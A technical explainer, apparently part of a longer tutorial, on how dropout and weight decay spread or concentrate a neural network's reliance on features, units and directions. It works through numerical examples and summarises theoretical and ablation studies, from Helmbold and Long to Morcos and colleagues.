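The even split has a clear advantage at small outputs. The difference vanishes at large outputs because a single remaining contribution of 10 is enough for a confident prediction. Under the logistic loss with dropout, each feature must be able to carry the decision alone, but making the contributions more equal beyond that point reduces the loss very little. The classifier with contributions of 50, 10, 10 and 10 gets 62% of its output from one feature, yet deleting that feature would not change any prediction. Its reliance is therefore concentrated when measured by output but not when measured by accuracy.

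### Features that disagree

Features in real data agree on some examples and conflict on others. Helmbold and Long construct datasets in which these conflicts determine the outcome, and compare dropout with L2 regularization on each.

In one of them, all examples belong to the same class. The first feature points to that class 90% of the time. The others are individually poor, but a narrow majority of them is always right. With 126 features, for example, 63 of the remaining 125 point to the correct class and 62 to the wrong one. A classifier that uses only these 125 features, weighted equally, makes no errors, and mild L2 regularisation also finds a classifier that makes none. Dropout with q = 0.5 gives the first feature so much weight that the resulting classifier is wrong at least 10% of the time.

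This happens because the majority is narrow. When dropout removes about half of the 125 votes, the remaining votes sum to an average of 0.5 in favour of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The vote is then little better than chance, while the first feature is right 90% of the time when it is present. Dropout therefore concentrates the prediction on the strongest single predictor and L2 spreads it out, whereas they did the opposite in the example with four redundant features.

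A smaller case has two features and three equally likely examples of one class, with feature values (10, −1), (1.1, −1) and (−1, 1.1). Equal weights classify all three correctly. But when dropout deletes the first feature, the second points the wrong way in two of the three examples, so its weight falls. With q of at least 1/3, the resulting classifier gets at least a third of the examples wrong, while L2 with λ up to 1/50 gets none wrong. The correct solution depends on each feature offsetting the other's errors, and dropout penalizes that dependence.

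Dropout does better than L2 on another of their datasets. The first feature is nearly always right but has a tiny activation, while at least 99 others have larger activations but are right only slightly more often than chance. The best classifier needs an enormous weight on the first feature for it to outweigh the rest. Dropout with q = 0.5 allows that weight, and the classifier is wrong only when the first feature is. L2 at the strength they analyse holds the weight down, and for large numbers of features the classifier is wrong at least 30% of the time. Dropout concentrates reliance here too, but on the most weakly activated feature. Reliance under dropout depends on how well a feature predicts when others are missing, and strong activation by itself brings no advantage.

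### Deep ReLU networks

In networks with hidden layers, dropout's effect is no longer a penalty in the usual sense, because it can be negative. Helmbold and Long (2017) show this for ReLU networks trained on squared error in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*. Their example has inputs 1 and −1, two hidden units, and weights of 1 throughout. Without dropout, the inputs cancel, so both hidden units and the network output 0. If the target is 8, the squared error is 64.

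Dropout with q = 0.5 on inputs and hidden units gives 16 equally likely masks. The network's output is nonzero only if the mask keeps the input 1 and drops the input −1. Each hidden unit then receives 2, and each hidden unit that the mask keeps passes on 4. The output is 8 for one mask, 4 for two masks and 0 for the other 13, so the average squared error is 54. Dropout lowers the training loss by 10 because its noise happens to move the output towards the target.

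If the target is 0 instead, the same network has no error without dropout and an average error of 6 with it, so the penalty is +6. In a linear or logistic model, dropout's penalty depends only on the inputs and weights, but in this network it also depends on the labels. If no weight, input or bias is negative, the penalty cannot be negative, because every ReLU unit stays in its linear range and the average output under dropout equals the full output.

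One property of dropout does carry over from linear models. Multiplying an input feature by a constant does not change how well the best network under dropout can fit the data, because the network can divide the feature's outgoing weights by the same constant so that every mask has the same effect as before. Doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's (with the biases adjusted to match) also leaves dropout's average loss unchanged.

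Unlike dropout, weight decay is sensitive to the scale of the inputs. Helmbold and Long analyze a network with one hidden layer that should output 1 for a given input vector and 0 for the zero vector. The best network under weight decay has an excess squared error of λ² divided by the squared length of the input vector, up to a maximum of 0.25. With λ = 0.5, the excess is 0.016 for a vector of length 4, 0.063 for length 2 and 0.25 for length 1. For shorter vectors, the best network has all weights at zero and outputs 0.5 for both inputs. Weight decay can therefore make a network ignore a weakly activated feature that predicts the target perfectly.

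They tested this difference by training small networks on ten random examples, with the inputs multiplied by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The training error hardly depended on the factor under dropout, but it did under weight decay. They add that the scale of the inputs can still affect how fast training converges and which of several equally good solutions it reaches. So gradient descent can still learn the strongest features first, even though the optimum under dropout is insensitive to scale.

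### Backup units

Dropout's inventors wanted to prevent units from depending on one another, but Helmbold and Long give a simple task on which dropout causes this dependence. The network should output 0 if all its inputs are 0, and 1 if all are 1. Positive weights are enough to solve this task, but with more than 18 inputs and sufficiently wide hidden layers, every network that is optimal under dropout has at least one negative weight.

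Negative weights are useful because they make the output independent of the number of surviving inputs. With three inputs, three hidden units can compute

- unit 1: x₁
- unit 2: x₂ − x₁
- unit 3: x₃ − x₂ − x₁

If the first input is present, only unit 1 is active, since the sums of the other two are zero or negative. If the mask deletes only the first input, unit 2 is active instead, and if it deletes the first two, unit 3 is. Exactly one unit is active unless all three inputs are missing. With 20 inputs and very wide layers, such a network reaches an average loss of about 0.0000005, while a network without negative weights cannot get below 0.0014.

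Each unit in this arrangement works only because its weights fit those of the others, which is called co-adaptation. The network can also tolerate losing an input while still depending on particular hidden units. After training, when all inputs are present, only the copies of unit 1 are active. Deleting the first input does no harm, because unit 2 replaces unit 1. Deleting all copies of unit 1 while keeping the inputs brings the output to 0, because the first input still suppresses the backup units.

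The theorem describes the best possible solution, and ordinary training only tends in that direction. In 1,000 pairs of five-input networks, with the same starting weights within each pair, the network trained with dropout ended up with more negative weights than the one trained without it in 584 pairs and fewer in 338.

### Equal units, fewer directions

The effect of dropout on a hidden layer is easiest to calculate if the units are linear, meaning they output their weighted sums without applying ReLU. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) studies networks with one such layer, trained on squared error with dropout on the hidden units.

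A unit with incoming weights v computes the activation v·x for an input x, and sends it to the outputs through its outgoing weights u. As in a linear model, dropout adds a variance of q/(1 − q) times the squared contribution, which here is the squared activation times |u|², the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Mianjy and colleagues assume inputs that are uncorrelated and have an average square of 1. The average squared activation is then |v|², the sum of the squared incoming weights. Summed over the units, the penalty is

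q/(1 − q) · (sum over units of |u|² · |v|²)

The product |u|·|v| is the typical size of a unit's contribution, so this is again a penalty on squared contributions. The data fix the input features, but training can change what each hidden unit responds to, so a network can reduce the penalty by reorganising its units without changing its output.

A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs has to triple the first input and copy the second to the corresponding outputs. The obvious solution assigns one hidden unit to each input. The products |u|·|v| are then 3 and 1, and the penalty at q = 0.5 is 9 + 1 = 10. The network computes the same outputs if the first unit instead has incoming weights (1.22, 0.71), the second has (1.22, −0.71), and each unit's outgoing weights equal its incoming ones. Both products are then 2, and the penalty falls to 4 + 4 = 8.

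Mianjy and colleagues prove that the best network under dropout has equal products for all units, however small the dropout rate. When they trained networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, the differences between the products quickly fell to zero, faster at higher dropout rates. They describe the result as a bias towards units of limited influence instead of "a few important ones", which formalizes the textbook claim.

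The same theorem has a second part that points the other way. After the units have equal products, the penalty depends only on the strengths of the directions that the network transmits. In the example these are 3 for the first input and 1 for the second. If r is the number of hidden units, the penalty is

q/(1 − q) · (sum of strengths)²/r

Minimising the squared error plus this penalty subtracts the same amount from every strength and sets any strength no larger than that amount to zero. With q = 0.5 and two units, the amount is 1, so strengths of 3 and 1 become 2 and 0, and the network ignores the second input. Both hidden units respond only to the first input, each with a product of 1.

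This network relies equally on its two units, each of which supplies half of the output. But it relies entirely on one input feature, although the data contain two useful ones. Dropout has made the units redundant by giving both of them the stronger feature. Mathematically, dropout favours low-rank weight matrices, which transmit few independent directions, and it spreads those directions over all the available units.

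The loss of weak directions depends on the width of the layer. With four units instead of two, the strengths become 2.33 and 0.33, and with 100 units they become 2.96 and 0.96. A wide layer has enough units to duplicate every feature, while in a narrow layer the duplicates of the strong feature displace the weak one. These results assume linear units, squared error and uncorrelated inputs of equal size.

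### Units that align in groups

Nonlinear networks show something similar. *Condensation* is the tendency of hidden units to form groups in which the units' incoming weights point in nearly the same direction. A condensed layer with 1,000 units may compute no more than a layer with ten. Zhang and Xu (2022) argue in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout* that dropout promotes condensation, and their explanation again uses squared contributions.

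Suppose two ReLU units have to produce an output of 4 on one training example and 2 on another. If each unit specialises in one example, the first contributes 4 and 0 on the two examples and the second contributes 0 and 2, so the sum of squared contributions is 16 + 4 = 20. If both units instead contribute 2 and 1, the sum is 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10, which halves the penalty. Deleting a specialised unit would leave one example with no output, whereas deleting one of the identical units would halve the output on both.

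Zhang and Xu prove a more general version for networks with one input and one ReLU layer that fit the training data exactly. Each ReLU unit adds a bend to the network's function. If two units face the same way and bend the function at different places between the same two neighbouring data points, away from the ends of the data, some tiny change to the weights lowers the dropout penalty without affecting the fit. The same is true if the function switches between curving upwards and downwards more often than the data require. Training with dropout therefore tends towards functions with few distinct bends.

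In their experiments, the researchers started networks with 1,000 hidden units from large random weights, a regime in which the incoming weights barely move during ordinary training. The weights stayed close to their starting values without dropout but gathered in a few directions with it. The units also condensed when the researchers first trained a network without dropout and then switched it on. Replacing the random masks with an explicit penalty on squared contributions had the same effect, so the penalty is enough to explain it. Training on batches of only two examples, which adds a different kind of noise, did not lead to any clear condensation.

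They also trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted the distinct directions among a layer's incoming weights, treating nearly parallel ones as the same. The networks with dropout tended to have fewer distinct directions. However, a network trained with dropout on a single data point did not condense. Weight decay can also make units condense, as the next section explains.

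Condensation gives a network copies of its important units, so ablating a few of them does little harm. The network does not necessarily use more features of the input, and training does not encourage more copies than the network needs at the dropout rate it was trained with.

### Combinations of features

Networks can also learn interactions, in which several features matter only together, such as a rule that applies only if three conditions hold at once. In *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects*, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana (2021) start from the fact that an interaction of k features survives dropout only if all k features do, which has probability (1 − q)^k. At q = 0.5, a single feature survives half the time, a pair a quarter of the time and a group of four about 6% of the time.

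They show that dropout on the inputs shrinks the average effect of an interaction by this factor, and that it also shrinks the part of the gradient that comes from interactions. The network therefore learns combinations of many features more slowly than it learns individual features. Their calculation leaves out the rescaling of the inputs that are kept, but the same factor appears when rescaling is included. If the target is a product of k features and the model has a single weight on that product, dropout with rescaling keeps the average of the product unchanged but increases its variance. The weight that minimises the squared error is then (1 − q)^k, whereas without dropout it would be 1.

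Lengerich and colleagues describe this as offsetting the number of possible interactions, which grows rapidly with k. With 25 inputs there are 300 pairs and more than a million groups of eight. At q = 0.5 the offset is only partial for small groups, because the number of groups times the probability that each survives rises until k = 8 and then falls.

In one experiment, networks were trained on 25 random inputs and a target of pure noise, so any effects they learned were spurious. The interactions in the trained networks were then measured by fitting decision trees of increasing depth to the networks' outputs. Higher dropout rates reduced the spurious effects overall, and most strongly reduced high-order interactions, which involve many inputs at once.

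Another experiment used data with real interactions between features. It added k random features to a text dataset with 20 classes, along with a further class that was correct whenever all k features exceeded 0.5. The best dropout rate fell as k increased, from 0.375 for one feature to 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three. On data about bicycle hire in New York, where the effects of the hour and the day of the week depend on each other, the best rate was 0.

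Weight decay had only a modest effect on interactions in the noise experiment, much smaller than dropout's, although textbooks often describe the two methods in the same terms. To match dropout, weight decay had to be so strong that training became unstable, and with λ above 0.2 the networks learned to output a constant.

The interaction account explains how dropout counteracts one kind of fragile reliance, in which the output fails if any one of several features is missing. It gives no reason to expect dropout to weaken a single dominant feature, because a feature that works alone has k = 1 and so gets the mildest discount, however much of the output it supplies. If the task requires several features at once, dropout cannot spread the reliance among them, because none can replace another, and it only makes the rule harder to learn.

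### Noise in the labels

Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, describe the whole course of training exactly. A "student" network learns from the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network, with random noise added to those outputs. Both networks have one hidden layer, and the student sees a new example at every step. For inputs with very many dimensions, a small set of equations describes how the student's units come to resemble the teacher's.

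In the simplest case, the teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two. Each student unit learns the teacher's direction and a random direction from the noise in the data. Without dropout, both units train on the same examples and learn similar random directions, which add up in the output. With dropout, each unit trains alone part of the time, so the random directions are less alike and partly cancel. At a dropout rate of 0.32 and moderate label noise, each unit matched the teacher less closely than without dropout because it received fewer updates, but the network as a whole made smaller errors.

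This benefit comes from averaging, as when one averages the readings of several thermometers with independent errors. Dropout makes the units alike in the part that predicts the target but less alike in their errors, so it does not make them identical.

The best dropout rate rises with the amount of label noise. Early in training, dropout helps only if the learning rate or the label noise is high enough, and the threshold falls as the student gets wider. With a one-unit teacher and no label noise, dropout helps a two-unit student once the learning rate exceeds 0.86 in the paper's units, while a learning rate of 0.15 is enough for a ten-unit student. If the learning rate is tuned as well, the best dropout rate early in training is zero, so a smaller learning rate can provide any benefit dropout gives at this stage.

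At first, all the student's units resemble the same mixture of the teacher's units. Later in training, each student unit normally settles on one teacher unit, a transition called specialisation. Mori and Mignacco show that above a critical dropout rate this transition does not happen, and the units remain copies of the same mixture. This agrees with the two-unit example of condensation, in which identical units had half the penalty of specialised ones.

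Whether that is harmful depends on the amount of label noise. With a lot of noise, a student that never specialised, at a dropout rate of 0.3, made smaller errors than one that specialised at a rate of 0.04. With little noise, little or no dropout worked best throughout training. At intermediate noise levels, a higher rate gave smaller errors before the transition and a lower rate did after it, so the best rate depended on the length of training.

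## Why weight decay can concentrate reliance in deep networks

In a linear model, weight decay shrinks the contributions of redundant features by the same factor, so the strongest feature keeps its share of the output. In a network with several layers, a feature's contribution depends on a product of weights, one from each layer it passes through. Weight decay still penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so the smallest penalty for a given product depends on how many weights are multiplied.

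### One unit with incoming and outgoing weights

A ReLU unit with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 contributes 4 to the output for an input of 1. A unit with both weights equal to 2 contributes the same amount for this and every other input, because halving the incoming weight halves the activation and doubling the outgoing weight makes up for it. But half the sum of squared weights is 8.5 for the first unit and 4 for the second.

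A unit usually has many incoming weights w and outgoing weights v. Write |w| and |v| for their lengths, the square roots of the sums of their squares. Over all possible rescalings, the lowest value of ½(|w|² + |v|²) is |w|·|v|, and the two lengths are then equal. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, prove that every ReLU unit has this balance in any network that minimises the training loss plus weight decay, provided that the decay leaves the biases alone. For a network with one hidden layer, they can therefore replace the sum of squared weights with

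sum over units of |w| · |v|

This is a group L1 penalty, which acts on whole units the way an ordinary L1 penalty acts on single weights. It does not square the products, so it can set a unit's weights to exactly zero. In the network of linear units from the previous section, dropout penalises the squares of the same products. One unit with a product of 4 and two units with products of 2 have dropout penalties in the ratio 16 to 8, so dropout favours the pair, while the weight decay penalty is 4 in both cases.

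In the four-feature model with activations 3, 1, 1 and 1 and a target of 1, suppose each feature passes through two weights in a row, u and v, so that its total weight is uv. The penalty is 0.6 times the sum of all squared weights. In *spred*, Ziyin and Wang (2023) prove that an L2 penalty of strength κ on both factors has the same minima as an L1 penalty of strength 2κ on their product. The proof covers any differentiable loss, and the extra weights create no new bad minima. Here the equivalent L1 strength is 1.2, the same as in the earlier L1 example, so the strong feature supplies the whole output of 0.8 and the three weak ones supply nothing. With a single layer of weights, the L2 penalty kept all four features in use.

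Gradient descent reaches this result because the gradient for each of a feature's two weights, u and v, is proportional to the other weight. Let G be the rate at which the loss falls as the product uv rises. If both weights equal w, the loss gradient raises each one at a rate of Gw, while decay of strength λ lowers it at a rate of λw. The weights grow if G is larger than λ and shrink towards zero if it is smaller. In the example, λ is 1.2. Once the output reaches 0.8, G is 1.2 for the strong feature, so its weights hold steady, and 0.4 for each weak feature, so their weights shrink towards zero. In a single layer, the loss gradient would raise the weight at the full rate G however small the weight became, so decay could never remove a useful feature entirely.

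### Longer paths

The same reasoning extends to a path of L weights in a row whose product is p, the path's strength. For a fixed product, the sum of squares is smallest when all the weights are equal. Three weights of 2 have a product of 8 and a sum of squares of 12, while 8, 1 and 1 have the same product and a sum of 66. Each weight in the cheapest path is p^(1/L), so the path costs

L · p^(2/L)

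Suppose a network can send a signal of total strength 1 through one path or split it between two separate paths of strength ½ each.

| Layers | One path of strength 1 | Two paths of strength ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.78 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.66 |

Splitting the signal halves the weight decay penalty with one layer, leaves it unchanged with two, and raises it by 26% with three. *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression* (2022) derives a penalty of this form for ReLU networks made of parallel subnetworks, and describes training them with weight decay as sparse regression on learned features.

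Depth also shrinks the advantage that strongly activated features have under weight decay. To make the same contribution, a feature with activation 3 needs a path one third as strong as a feature with activation 1 does. Its penalty is one ninth of the weaker feature's with one layer, one third with two layers, and about half with three. In deeper networks, the penalty therefore depends less on which feature a path carries and more on how many paths there are.

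Weight decay can also stop a weak path of three or more layers from growing. In a path with three equal weights w, the loss gradient increases each weight at a rate of G·w² while decay shrinks it at a rate of λw, so the path grows only if w is above λ/G. If G is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, any path whose weights are below 0.1 shrinks toward zero, even if its feature would be useful. Which features the network keeps can therefore depend on its random starting weights.

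### Shared weights

The model above is simplified because each path has its own weights. In a real network, many paths can share a first-layer weight, so a path's weight decay penalty depends on which other paths use its weights.

*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) gives an exact formula for the lowest possible sum of squared weights in L fully connected linear layers that together compute a given matrix. This minimum is L times the sum of s^(2/L) over the matrix's singular values s, which are the strengths of the independent directions that the network transmits. The formula matches the path formula, with directions in place of paths. Weight decay on two layers penalises the sum of the strengths. With more layers, it favours a few strong directions over many weak ones, so the matrix tends to have low rank.

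A network can concentrate on one direction without concentrating on one input feature, because a direction can combine several features. A fully connected linear network with a single output transmits only one direction, whatever its depth. In the four-feature example, the network with the smallest weight-decay penalty still weights the features in the proportions 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the strong feature supplies 75% of the output, as it does with a single layer.

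The kind of concentration weight decay produces depends on the architecture. According to *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026), it favours solutions that use few frequencies in convolutional linear networks. In diagonal networks, where each feature has its own chain of weights, it favours solutions that use few features.

All these results describe the solution with the lowest penalty, which ordinary training may not reach. *PathProx* (2022) notes that gradient descent with weight decay rarely produces the sparse solutions that the theory predicts, and proposes another algorithm that tends to find them. With two layers, the group L1 penalty does not require a sparse solution, because splitting one unit into two that compute the same thing need not increase the penalty. For networks with one input and one hidden layer, Parhi and Nowak show only that at least one best solution has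 fewer units than there are training examples, if the network also has a direct linear connection from input to output.

### Filters that stop responding

Convolutional networks show the effect clearly under some optimisers. In *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018) trained a network with 1,856 filters (the convolutional counterpart of units) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. They counted a filter as inactive if it gave almost no response to any training image.

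| Training | Inactive filters, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Inactive filters, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no regularisation | 3% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Adam, L2 penalty of 0.0001 | 71% | 10.5% | 47% |
| Adam, decoupled decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% |
| SGD, no regularisation | 0% | 11.3% | 0% |
| SGD, L2 penalty of 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% |
| SGD, L2 penalty of 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% |

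Almost no filters were inactive without regularisation. With SGD, filters became inactive only when the penalty was strong enough to reduce accuracy, while Adam with an L2 penalty made most of the CIFAR-10 filters inactive without reducing accuracy. On CIFAR-100, deleting the 47% of filters that Adam with L2 had made inactive removed 74% of the convolutional weights and left the test error at 36.6%.

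Mehta and colleagues trace the difference to selective filters, which respond to only a small part of the training images. Such a filter receives a gradient only from those images, but the regulariser shrinks its weights at every step. In the later layers, Adam learned more selective filters than SGD did. An L2 penalty adds to the problem under Adam because it shrinks weights with small gradients fastest, as explained in the first section. The researchers did not establish why Adam produces more selective filters.

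The share of inactive filters was lower on harder tasks. It fell from 70% for computer-drawn objects on a plain background to 57% for the same objects on a cluttered one, and the effect disappeared on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Even on CIFAR-10, about 540 filters remained active, and the count alone does not establish whether a few of them supply most of the output.

### Units that lose to the decay

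In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured how computation is distributed across the remaining units. They trained ReLU networks to add two numbers modulo 31, where the count returns to 0 after 30. On such tasks, networks often fit the training examples long before they learn the rule, a delay known as grokking. To measure concentration, the researchers applied the formula for the effective number of features to the lengths of the outgoing weight vectors of the 256 units in the first hidden layer.

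With Adam and an L2 penalty, the effective number was about 154, and 84 units had almost no outgoing weight. When the network first fitted the training data, nearly all units had similar outgoing weights. The concentration came later, as the effective number fell during the delay before the network learned the rule.

The researchers then rescaled the gradients so that every unit's incoming weights received a gradient of the same size. The effective number rose to 254, but test accuracy fell by about two percentage points. They ran two more versions to test whether the gradients themselves mattered or their size relative to the decay. Rescaling only each unit's decay gave the same even spread. Equalising the gradients while keeping each unit's ratio of gradient to decay left the layer concentrated. A unit therefore stays in use if its gradient is large relative to its decay, which matches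 the comparison of G with λ above.

The networks also differed in how many units they relied on. Sager and colleagues deleted single units and recorded the change in the score for the correct answer. By this measure, the effective number of units was about 108 with ordinary training and 205 with equalised gradients. They also deleted units one after another, each time choosing the one whose deletion reduced accuracy most. Test accuracy fell below 50% after 23 deletions in the ordinary network and after 61 in the equalised one.

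The optimiser also mattered in a language model with 30 million parameters. Adam with an L2 penalty left 24% of the units in the feed-forward layers nearly unused, compared with 0.9% for AdamW. Language models are usually trained with AdamW, so the 24% figure is weak evidence of how they normally turn out.

### Fewer directions

In the theory for linear layers, weight decay reduces the number of directions that a network transmits. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tested this on four practical networks: an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. Yunis varied the decay strength from 0 to 0.1 for the classifier and from 0 to 10 for the others, and measured how evenly the singular values of each weight matrix were distributed.

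Stronger decay left fewer dominant directions in all four networks, and at the highest strengths the weights collapsed. The number of dominant directions also fell during training at ordinary settings. To check whether these directions matter, Yunis removed half of the singular values from every matrix except the last. Keeping the stronger half left performance close to that of the full network. This is evidence that the networks rely on the strong directions, but half of all directions is still a large number.

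The attention layers in transformers, which determine how strongly each word draws on other words, multiply a query matrix by a key matrix with no nonlinear function in between. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, showed that L2 regularisation of the two matrices penalises the sum of the singular values of their product. In their experiments, weight decay considerably reduced the rank of this product, which could harm a language model's performance.

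Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) revisited the question with larger models in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*. In a model with about one billion parameters, trained with AdamW, a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product. Another product in the same attention layers, which determines what information passes on, stayed near full rank. At 0.1, the setting most developers use, the query-key product also stayed close to full rank, so weight decay concentrated these layers very little.

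*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that the share of near-zero weights rose with decay strength in models with 1.2 billion parameters, also trained with AdamW. This is weaker evidence of concentration because the study counts weights below fixed thresholds such as 0.001, and more weights fall below these thresholds even if decay shrinks all weights by the same factor.

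### Many units, few directions

Weight decay can also leave many units in use but make them compute the same thing, which the previous section described as condensation under dropout. A condensed network tolerates the loss of a few units, but it may still use only a few different features. The group L1 penalty gives a reason to expect condensation under weight decay. Suppose two units are active on the same training examples and have equal outgoing weights, incoming weights at right angles to each other, and a product |w|·|v| of 1 each. The penalty is 2. On those examples, two units that share the direction halfway between can produce the same output with products of 0.71 each, so the penalty falls to 1.41.

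In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) follow the process through training. They start a ReLU network with one hidden layer from large random weights, as Zhang and Xu did in their dropout experiments. Their main experiment has 200 units, a single input and four training points, and goes through three stages:

1. *Fitting.* The network fits the data within about 450 passes over the training set, while the units still point in many directions.
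2. *Compression.* Until about pass 16,000, weight decay shrinks the units' contributions. The output falls slightly short of the targets, and this error grows as the weights shrink.
3. *Condensation.* The contributions are now almost constant, but the remaining error turns each unit towards one of a few directions. By pass 80,000 the units form two tight groups, and the network's function is close to the one that generated the data.

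Weight decay directly only shrinks weights, but it turns them indirectly by preventing the network from fitting the data exactly. The remaining error keeps turning the units. The analysis of the last stage shows that units near one of the attracting directions approach each other exponentially fast if that direction moves slowly and the units are already balanced.

Xu and colleagues prove these results only for networks with one hidden layer and one input. With other target functions, the units gathered in more directions than the target contained. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, a weight decay of 0.8 aligned the rows of the query and key matrices, but no corresponding theory exists for transformers yet.

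### Memorising units

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) studied a task in which they could tell useful units from harmful ones. For *To Grok or Not to Grok*, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units on addition modulo 97, and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones. Because the units used a squaring function instead of ReLU, the exact solution is known, and in it each unit's weights form a regular wave over the 97 numbers. They scored every unit by how closely its weights followed such a wave.

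Without regularisation, the network answered test examples correctly and also reproduced the wrong training answers. Its units fell into two groups. Deleting units starting with those whose weights were least regular made the network reproduce fewer of the wrong answers, while test accuracy stayed high. Starting with the most regular units lowered test accuracy, but the network kept reproducing the wrong answers.

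With a decay of 5 under AdamW, the network memorised only some of the wrong answers. With a decay of 15, it memorised none and gave the correct result even for mislabelled training examples, and nearly all its units had regular weights. With a decay of 20, the network first learned the rule and then lost it as its weights shrank towards zero.

In this task, weight decay increased the number of units that carried out the rule, and Doshi and colleagues stress that these units produce the result collectively. The network lost memorising units, which each served a few odd examples. A unit that follows the rule helps with most of the training data, so it receives a gradient from most of it, which may explain why it withstands the decay. The selective filters in the convolutional networks were at the same disadvantage as the memorising units. Removing selective units is not always an improvement,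 however, because a rare feature can be correct.

Dropout had a similar effect in this network. The researchers explain it by redundancy. The rule needs only 49 different wave frequencies, so a layer of 500 units can hold several units for each frequency and tolerate the loss of some, whereas a memorised answer has no such backup. But the effect did not carry over well to other networks:

- In ReLU networks with one hidden layer, even moderate dropout rates left the network unable to learn either the rule or the wrong answers.
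- In transformers, dropout rates above 0.1 did not help.
- On MNIST with corrupted labels, more dropout lowered both training and test accuracy, while weight decay again prevented memorisation.

### Where weight decay still spreads reliance

The textbook claim that weight decay spreads weight across redundant features holds best when the features feed the same unit. Suppose that two redundant features both have an activation of 1, and that a unit has to receive a total of 1 from them. If the penalty is the sum of squared weights, using one feature with a weight of 1 gives a penalty of 1, while using both with weights of 0.5 gives 0.5. If the signal then passes through one more weight and the output must still be 1, the lowest penalty is 1.41 for the even split and 2 for the single feature. With two more weights, it is 2.38 and 3. Splitting has the lower penalty at every depth because it happens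 within one unit's incoming weights. If each feature instead has its own separate path to the output, splitting gives the same penalty as using one feature with two layers, and a higher penalty with three. An even split also requires the features to be equally strong, as in a linear model.

The claim also applies to the last layer if the layers below it are frozen, as when someone trains only a new output layer for an existing network. The activations are then fixed, so the last layer behaves like the linear models described earlier.

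If all layers train together, the activations can change too. Take two redundant units that must together contribute 5 to the output, in a network with two layers of weights. They could have activations of 2 and 1 and outgoing weights of 2 and 1, contributing 4 and 1. Or both could have activations and weights of 1.58, contributing 2.5 each. In both cases, the outgoing weights minimize the last layer's L2 penalty for those activations. The penalty over both layers is also the same, so the split depends on the starting weights and the course of training. With a third layer, the uneven split has the lower penalty.

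## What ablation shows about reliance in trained networks

In theory, dropout and weight decay can each spread a network's reliance across many features or concentrate it on a few, depending on the loss, the depth and how much the features overlap. Ablation experiments show which effect occurred in a particular network.

### Ablation curves

Deleting a single unit often changes little, because another unit can compensate for its loss. Experimenters therefore delete more and more units and plot accuracy against the share deleted. This cumulative ablation curve starts at the intact network's accuracy and falls to chance once all units are deleted.

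The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. Suppose a network that sorts images into ten classes is always right when intact, and its accuracy is 98%, 90%, 60% and 10% after it loses a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its units. With straight lines between these points, the area is 0.76. For a network whose accuracy falls to 72%, 30%, 15% and 10% at the same points, the area is 0.43.

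The effect of deleting units depends on the order in which they are deleted. In the credit-scoring network from the first section, three of 1,000 units supply 97% of every score. Deleting 100 units at random leaves all three in place about 73% of the time, while deleting the three strongest units ruins every prediction. Random deletion does more damage to predictions that need many particular units together. If a prediction needs ten, deleting a tenth of a large layer at random leaves them all in place only 35% of the time. A steep drop in performance under random deletion is therefore evidence that the remaining units can't compensate for the deleted ones, whether the network relies on many units or a few.

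### Networks that memorise

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ran the best-known experiments of this kind in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they treated each channel as one unit and deleted channels only in the last three layers. They averaged each curve over ten random deletion orders.

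To make some networks memorise, researchers shuffled the labels of a share of the training images. A network can fit shuffled labels only by storing the answer for each image. All the networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training images, and the researchers then measured how this accuracy fell as they deleted units. It fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, although a larger share of shuffled labels did not always mean a faster fall. Adding random noise to every unit, instead of deleting some, also harmed the memorising networks more.

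Morcos and colleagues explain this by the amount of information each network has to store. One rule can cover thousands of images, whereas memorised answers take up more of the network's capacity. In their account, a memorising network depends on more units and each is harder to replace, so deleting units at random is more likely to remove something the network needs.

The relationship also held for networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and CIFAR-10 training data, the five that generalised best withstood deletion better than the five that generalised worst. In a second experiment, the researchers trained 192 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of settings such as learning rate and batch size. The area under the ablation curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they drew 48 settings at random and picked the one with the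 largest area, that setting was among the five most accurate 83% of the time, and its test accuracy averaged one percentage point below the best.

As an MNIST network trained, the area under its ablation curve began to shrink when the training and test losses started to diverge. Someone without spare test data could therefore use the curve to decide when to stop training. However, these correlations do not establish that making a network more robust to deletion would improve its accuracy, since a better learning rate could improve both.

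### Just enough copies

Dropout deletes units throughout training, which should make a network more robust to deletion. Morcos and colleagues argue that this robustness should extend only up to the dropout rate used in training. A network can guard against dropout by copying the information in one unit to several others, but training rewards only as many copies as that rate requires.

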